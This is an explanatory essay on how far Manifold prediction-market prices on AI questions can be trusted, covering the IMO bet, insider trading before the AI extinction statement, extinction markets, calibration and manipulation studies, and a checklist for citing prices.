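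Even one bit probably overstates the evidence in Yudkowsky's favor. His 16% was for the looser event, to which Christiano would have given 10%, so the ratio is 1.6 rather than 2. Christiano also accepted that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, and he withdrew the suggestion that observers should double the weight they give Yudkowsky. One commenter would have raised it by only 5%. Both men had thought gold unlikely, and their Brier scores, 0.85 for Christiano and 0.71 for Yudkowsky, were far worse than the 0.25 they would have received for answering 50%.

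Bets like this are a slow way to compare forecasters. If 16% had been exactly right, Yudkowsky would have gained about 0.05 bits per bet on average, so he would have needed about 20 such bets to expect a lead of one bit.

The result is even weaker evidence about their wider disagreement over how suddenly AI will become powerful. Christiano called the bet mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and the two had failed to find a clean disagreement closer to the real dispute. He wrote beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and that he would move less if the hardest problems stayed unsolved, as the sixth did. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the gold medals revealed little about progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and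 the sixth was far harder. With different problems, the same systems might have missed gold or shown much more.

### Insiders and the statement on AI extinction

Christiano and Yudkowsky had no special knowledge of the answer, but some traders on a set of markets in May 2023 did. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, was collecting signatures from researchers and company heads for a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. On 20 May a Manifold user called Quinesweeper, who knew about this effort, created markets on whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July.

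*Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement*, the company's account, describes the trading that followed in the May market. Traders with no inside information quickly bet the price down from 50% to 10%. A user called Firstuserhere, who worked on AI and suspected that a letter existed, bought YES in bets of around Ṁ300, then worth about $3. The market was so thin that each bet made the price spike before other traders pushed it back down. Quinesweeper also bought YES, which led some users to suspect a plan to resolve the market dishonestly.

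The Center privately asked Quinesweeper to delete the market. He sold his shares, hid the market from the site's listings and asked Manifold to remove it. Chen replied that Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect information. Staff suggested hiding revealing comments, which only drew more attention. After the statement was out, Manifold learned which organisation had objected.

By then other insiders were buying. One had seen the letter, the signatories and the release date, and had told two friends. They flooded the comments with jokes so that the high price would look like a prank. Firstuserhere had truthfully denied having inside information, but later got the release date from contacts and kept buying without correcting the denial. Several insiders agreed not to buy above 55% so they could keep buying shares cheaply. Readers could infer from those bids that the buyers put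 the probability at 55% or higher, when the buyers were nearly certain.

One of the site's best forecasters, a user called Jack, was 95% sure that someone had inside information. He noticed that Firstuserhere was paying up to 90% for YES in the June and July markets but usually only 30–40% in the May market. He inferred that the date was uncertain, gave May a 55% chance, and bought NO in that market and YES in the later ones. The statement came out on 30 May. Jack lost heavily on the May market and recovered part of the loss on the other two. His reasoning was sensible, but he mistook the price the insiders hoped to pay for a sign of what they knew.

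Defenders of the trading can say that it informed people, since several outsiders worked out a week or two early that a statement was coming. Dan Hendrycks, who directs research at the Center, replied that an early leak might have come before his organisation had a press release ready and weakened the statement. A lawyer commenting on the affair added that leaks make organisations more secretive the next time. The critics seem to have the better case. Nobody needed to know about a press statement ten days early, and the Center had a good reason to choose when to release it. The case for trading could be stronger if a company were hiding a dangerous test result.

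The researcher Katja Grace profited from knowing when the statement would appear, without leaking anything early. She had signed it and heard when it was due, so she stayed up refreshing the page and bought YES, from 59% to 92%, once it was public.

### Extinction and distant dates

Some of the beliefs that matter most to people who worry about AI make poor markets. If AI kills everyone, nobody can collect on YES. A trader who cares only about winning mana should never buy YES on extinction, whatever she believes, so the price depends on people who buy it to make a point. A commenter replying to Kendiukhov in *AI Doom Markets* called such markets "mana-weighted polls".

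As with the wrestler who might become president, the long wait for a payout gives sceptics little reason to correct the price. Suppose YES on extinction by the end of 2040 stands at 20% in late 2026. A trader who is sure that humanity will survive can buy NO at Ṁ0.80 and collect Ṁ1 fourteen years later, but that returns only about 1.6% a year, and she can earn more by betting on next month's model releases.

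The resulting error can be large even when the question doesn't involve a catastrophe. If a trader discounts mana at 5% a year, Ṁ1 in ten years is worth Ṁ0.61 to her now. If she thinks an event has a 70% chance, she will pay at most Ṁ0.43 for YES and Ṁ0.18 for NO, so she has no reason to trade while the price is between 43% and 82%. *Save 2050* (2026) points out that nothing pulls the price towards the truth in the meantime either. The price of a futures contract has to meet the commodity's actual price when the contract expires, but a price on 2050 has no such anchor for decades and may be mostly noise and sentiment.

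Manifold has tried to pay traders for waiting. In January 2026, Manifold's *New financial system* (2026) announced 5% annual interest on positions, along with loans that cost 0.03% a day. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* had argued for interest because a loan returns only part of the stake, while interest can make up for the whole delay. At 5%, it would close the gap in the example above. Manifold soon withdrew the interest, partly because users were creating fake markets to collect it. Manifold's *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026) points out that interest doesn't help a skilled trader who expects to earn more elsewhere. The loans remain, but one heavy user who had reached the loan limit complained of having no mana to take a return of over 5% on a three-year market.

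Another remedy is to ask about events that people would survive. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post, offers markets on smaller death tolls from AI, from which readers could extrapolate to larger ones. This assumes that small disasters would come first, which many people who fear extinction deny. It can also be hard to decide whether AI is to blame for the deaths. The author hadn't decided, when asked, whether a pandemic would count if a laboratory had used AI to design the virus.

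A market can also be about what experts will say. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* depends on whether the median answer in the next big survey of AI researchers exceeds 5%. It should resolve within a few years, but a commenter noted that the median had been exactly 5% in both 2022 and 2023, perhaps because 5% is a convenient way to say "small but not negligible". Traders are mostly betting on whether researchers will keep giving that answer. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe*, which had attracted 17 traders, is to be resolved by asking experts in 2100 what probability would have been right in 2023. Only survivors could answer, and they would know how things had turned out.

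*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that doesn't need the outcome to pay forecasters. They report probabilities in turn, and the market may end at random after each report. It then pays nearly all of them according to how close they came to the final forecast, under a rule that rewards a forecaster most, on average, for reporting the probability she expects the last forecaster to give. If the last forecaster will know everything she knows and more, her best guess at that number is her own probability. Forecasters can therefore be paid without waiting for the outcome, even if it would leave no one alive to collect. But if every forecaster shares the same mistaken view of AI, the market will reward them for agreeing on it. Manifold's ordinary markets don't use this design.

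For now, someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe can make better use of nearer-term questions that follow from her view, such as whether governments will agree to a moratorium by 2033. She can also bet privately, because a sceptic can pay her up front and she can repay more later if everyone is still alive. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn, who bet on catastrophe, said he valued the wager partly because it showed how serious he was.

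## How far to trust a Manifold price on AI

Manifold's final prices have a good record. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared the last price in 6,272 markets on outside events, such as elections and technology releases, with what happened. On average the prices were 0.9 percentage points too high, and their Brier score was 0.049.

Both figures are very good, but they flatter the site. By the time a market closes, traders have often seen the news that settles it, and only 17% of these markets finished between 20% and 80%. Someone who cites a market on AI usually does so months earlier, when prices are less reliable:

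| When the price was read | Markets still open | Average excess over the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| At the opening | 6,272 | 7.6 points |
| 1 day after opening | 5,437 | 5.5 points |
| 7 days after opening | 4,356 | 6.5 points |
| 7 days before closing | 4,356 | 1.3 points |
| 1 day before closing | 5,437 | 0.2 points |
| Final price | 6,272 | 0.9 points |

The two seven-day rows cover the same markets, so the fall from 6.5 points to 1.3 isn't due to a change in the sample. The Brier score also improves over a market's life. For markets opened since the start of 2025, it was 0.183 a day after opening and 0.062 at the end.

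Much of the early overpricing seems to come from the starting price. About 90% of the markets opened at the default of 50%, but only 42% resolved YES. On the first day, human traders other than the creator pushed prices down by an average of 4.5 points, which wasn't enough.

Knowing about this lean towards YES doesn't help a reader much. Subtracting 5.5 points from every price would lower the Brier score by only 0.055², or 0.003. Chen and colleagues fitted a more flexible correction to older markets, but it did not improve the early prices of newer ones. Early prices are poor mainly because traders don't know much yet.

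Traders are less accurate about other people's plans. In 6,150 markets about the creator's own future, such as whether he would finish a draft by Friday, final prices were on average 4.4 percentage points too high. Where the final price was between 20% and 80%, they were 9.4 points too high. Prices were too high even when the creator never bet, so other traders' optimism was enough to inflate them. A researcher who creates a market on whether she will finish her AI safety paper on time should expect the price to be too high.

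### The record on AI questions

Those figures cover all subjects together. A post from mid-2026, *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, sorted Manifold's resolved yes/no markets by topic and gave each topic a Brier skill score. The skill score compares the market prices with a forecaster who always answers with the topic's base rate, the share of its markets that resolve YES. If the base rate is *b*, that forecaster's Brier score is *b*(1 − *b*), and the skill score is 1 − Brier/(*b*(1 − *b*)), where Brier is the Brier score of the prices. A skill score of 0 means the prices were as accurate as the base rate, and 1 means they were perfect.

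| Topic | Markets | Resolved YES | Skill 3 days after opening | Skill midway | Skill 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 333 | 37% | 0.305 | 0.403 | 0.671 |
| US politics | 6,146 | 36% | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 34% | 0.230 | 0.402 | 0.683 |
| AI | 4,215 | 32% | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 37% | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 |
| AI safety | 464 | 24% | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 |

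About a third of AI markets resolve YES, and always answering 32% would have given a Brier score of 0.217. Market prices scored about 0.181 three days after opening, 0.149 midway and 0.079 three days before resolution. So the price of a new AI market is only a little more accurate than the constant 32% forecast. Across all topics, prices in new markets that took about a year to resolve had essentially no forecasting skill.

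Early prices in this data were also about 8 points too high across the whole site. The author was puzzled that Manifold's users seemed to think "Everything Always Happens". A simpler explanation is that markets tend to open at the default price of 50%. If AI markets do too, the effect would be larger for them, because they would start about 18 points above their base rate.

A commenter pointed out a serious flaw in the post. It kept only markets that had lasted at least seven days and attracted at least three traders, which nobody could have known when the early prices were set. The seven-day rule probably exaggerates the lean towards YES. For example, if a market is on whether a laboratory will release a model by June, and the model comes out on the market's third day, the rule drops a YES from the sample. If the model had not come out, the market would have stayed open and counted as a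 NO. The author tried to fix the problem, but found that Manifold overwrites a market's closing date when the market resolves early. He then said he would hide the post and rework it.

The lean is probably real, since Chen and colleagues found one without the seven-day rule. The exact skill scores are less reliable. Both datasets also exclude unresolved markets. AI markets with a 2030 deadline that have already resolved will mostly be those where the event has happened. Manifold therefore has almost no track record on the long-range AI questions that people most want to cite.

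### The comparison with Metaculus

Early in Manifold's history, a Metaculus employee compared the two sites on 64 questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. Averaged over each question's life, the Brier score was 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold, and Metaculus did better on 48 of the questions. The comparison was fair in that both sites had the same questions over the same period. But the questions had far more forecasters on Metaculus, many were about the war in Ukraine, and the bot's owner had picked them by personal preference. Some of the Manifold copies may have had fewer than ten trades. The result is therefore weak evidence about how accurate a busy Manifold market is today.

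In 2024 the user who valued Manifold mainly as an odd form of social media made a broader case against it, citing its persistent lean towards YES and the sites' overall Brier scores, 0.111 for Metaculus and 0.168 for Manifold. Another frequent user replied that the overall scores can't be compared because Metaculus selects its questions carefully, while Manifold hosts thousands that almost nobody trades. The critic agreed that the overall scores deserved little weight.

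Raw scores can be misleading, as the topic data shows. Early prices on AI safety questions had a Brier score of about 0.164, better than the 0.181 for AI in general, but they showed less skill. A larger share of AI safety questions resolve NO, so a forecaster can score well on them without knowing much.

### How long a single bet can distort a price

Manifold's users can also move prices on purpose. Manifold argues on its calibration page that markets resist this, because a wrong price gives other traders a reason to correct it. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this claim between December 2023 and April 2024. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In one group they bought YES until the price rose by 5 points, in another they bought NO until it fell by 5 points, and they left the third alone. They had no special knowledge of the questions, so a well-functioning market should have reversed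 the price changes.

Other traders undid only part of them. The gap between the YES and NO groups started at 10 points. It was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. How much traders reversed in the first week depended on the market:

| Type of market | Reversed in a week | Other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| Above the median total volume | 31% | 19% |
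| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question also on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |

All four differences are in the direction the researchers expected, but only the one for recent trading is significant at the usual 5% level. Even the quarter of markets with the most traders, an average of 56 each, reversed just 37% in a week.

In the researchers' model, a push can last for two reasons. First, traders who size their bets cautiously, as under the Kelly rule, don't push the price all the way back. In simulations with 11 traders, this alone left about 60% of the push in place. Second, traders may treat the price as evidence. If a trader's own estimate is π and the price is *p*, her revised estimate is λ*p* + (1 − λ)π, where λ is the weight she gives the price. If she thought the chance was 50% and gives the price half the weight, a push to 55% moves her estimate to 52.5%,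 so she has less reason to push the price back. A separate forecast on Metaculus gives her other evidence, which may explain why markets with such a forecast recovered faster.

Rasooly and Rozzi's sample excluded markets with fewer than ten traders, which are probably easier to distort, and markets that would have cost more than Ṁ200 (then about $2) to move by 5 points. It also excluded questions that wouldn't resolve by the end of 2025. Many AI questions are very long-run, and Rasooly and Rozzi suspected that such markets are easier to manipulate.

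From December 2024 the researchers repeated the experiment on 110 of Manifold's sweepcash markets, pushing each price by 4 points, which cost about $16 on average. Prices again recovered only partly, even with cash at stake. They seemed to recover faster than in the first experiment, but the sample was too small to be sure, and the difference disappeared when the researchers compared only markets with recent trading.

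A 5-point push does little harm to a price's accuracy. If the price was well calibrated beforehand, the push adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to its expected Brier score. The push matters more to someone trying to interpret small movements. If an AI market rises from 50% to 55% in the week a laboratory publishes a safety report, the report may have changed people's minds, or one person may have spent Ṁ100.

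### Who sets the prices

The median market in Chen and colleagues' sample of outside events had only 12 traders besides the creator, who together had bought about Ṁ1,500 of shares. Bots made 18% of these purchases in the average market, and their purchases ended up on the winning side about 17 percentage points less often than others in the same market. The bots may not be losing mana, though, because a bot that buys unlikely outcomes at Ṁ0.10 can lose most of its bets and still break even. Overall, the bots' orders moved prices neither towards the right answer nor away from it.

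The human traders are an unusual group. According to an informal user survey that Rasooly and Rozzi cite with some caution, they are heavily male, mostly American and much more likely to vote Democratic than Republican. Most identify with or are interested in rationalism, a movement centred on forums such as LessWrong that tries to improve people's reasoning and has long been interested in AI risk. *Survey Results Pt. 4*, which covers the philosophical questions in a survey of about 150 users, gives a sense of how much they agree. On Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing between boxes that divides professional philosophers, 129 chose the answer popular on LessWrong and 13 chose the other. Nine expected a superintelligence or other advanced technology to resurrect them after death, and eight expected heaven or hell. People who volunteer for such a survey may be more committed than the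 average trader.

Manifold's traders probably share some opinions about AI, and trading corrects a shared mistake only if someone who disagrees bets enough mana to move the price. The obvious test is to compare prices for the same AI question on Manifold, Metaculus and the cash exchanges, but matching questions are hard to find. The magazine Asterisk (2026) analysed thousands of markets on Kalshi and Polymarket and found too little overlap to compare them with Manifold or Metaculus. Manifund's *Comparing forecasting platform accuracy* describes a project that had matched 43 questions, on all topics, across Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold, but wasn't ready to report results.

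Questions that look alike often have different resolution criteria. *Forecasting AGI* compared older Manifold and Metaculus forecasts of when artificial general intelligence would arrive and noted that such differences could explain the gap between them. Manifold's question required an AI that could perform any intellectual task a human can, which left more to the judge's discretion than Metaculus's criteria did.

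Even if two sites' questions match exactly, a gap between their forecasts doesn't show which site is wrong. Suppose Manifold's price is 60% and another site's forecast is 50% on each of a long series of AI questions, and 50% is the true probability. The other site's expected Brier score is better by only 0.01 per question, so you would need about 780 independent questions for an 80% chance of showing that it was more accurate.

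Cash prices aren't a reliable benchmark either. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) studied 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that prices far from resolution tend to be too close to 50%. On Kalshi, a political contract priced at 70% a week before resolution had a true chance of roughly 83%. Le didn't separate out AI markets, so the study doesn't show how to adjust an AI price. Asterisk's author, who runs an AI forecasting company, judged the AI markets on the cash exchanges too poor to inform any decision. Kalshi's weekly markets on the best AI, for example, depend on a ranking by user votes. Play money may not be much of a handicap. Hypermind (2026), which runs a play-money market, reports that its accuracy is about equal to Polymarket's and Kalshi's, though it has an interest in saying so.

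The topic scores give a rough idea of how much users' shared beliefs could have skewed AI prices. Three days after markets opened, AI ranked near the middle of 100 topics. If every AI price had been 20 points too high, the error would have added 0.04 to the Brier score and lowered the skill score by about 0.18. Without that error, AI markets would have had a skill score of about 0.35, higher than all but two of the 100 topics, which seems unlikely for a subject so hard to forecast. A skew of 5 points would have lowered it by only about 0.01, too small to detect in this data. The direction of any skew is also unclear, since the Olympiad market was priced well below 50% just before AI systems won gold.

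### Checks before citing a price

A reader can check most of what matters on the market's own page in a few minutes.

- Traders. Manifold reports that calibration stops improving somewhere between 10 and 20 traders. With fewer than ten, the price is best described as the opinion of a few people. More than 20 still helps, because traders in busier markets undo stray bets faster.
- Volume and recent activity. In the topic data, prices in markets with very little trading were barely better than the base rate, and the first Ṁ1,000 of volume brought most of the improvement. It is also worth looking for trades in the past day or week. Manifold also shows how far a bet would move the price before anyone places it. If Ṁ50 would move it by 10 points, the exact figure means little.
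- Time to close. For a new market with a deadline years away, the base rate of similar questions may be as good a guide as the price. On the cash exchanges, Asterisk found that volume went with accuracy only in markets lasting at least 90 days, so a long-dated market with little trading deserves particular suspicion.
- The same question elsewhere. A similar forecast on Metaculus or a cash exchange is some reassurance, unless traders copied one from the other. If the forecasts differ, the resolution criteria are the first place to look. Brier.fyi, a site by the developer wasabipesto, lets readers explore the past accuracy of Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket.
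- Wording. The title is often looser than the rules, and the comments may contain later clarifications. As with the Olympiad markets, the price can depend heavily on what counts.
- The creator's stake. About 60% of creators in Chen and colleagues' sample of outside events had traded in their own market. Their purchases won no more often than strangers' did, so there is no sign that creators generally resolve questions in their own favour. A large position still matters when the answer depends on the creator's judgement.

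A citation of a Manifold price should include the date and the number of traders. "Fourteen traders on Manifold had it at 62% on 5 December, with three years to go" lets readers judge how much weight to give the price, whereas "Manifold says 62%" suggests a large crowd and a settled view.
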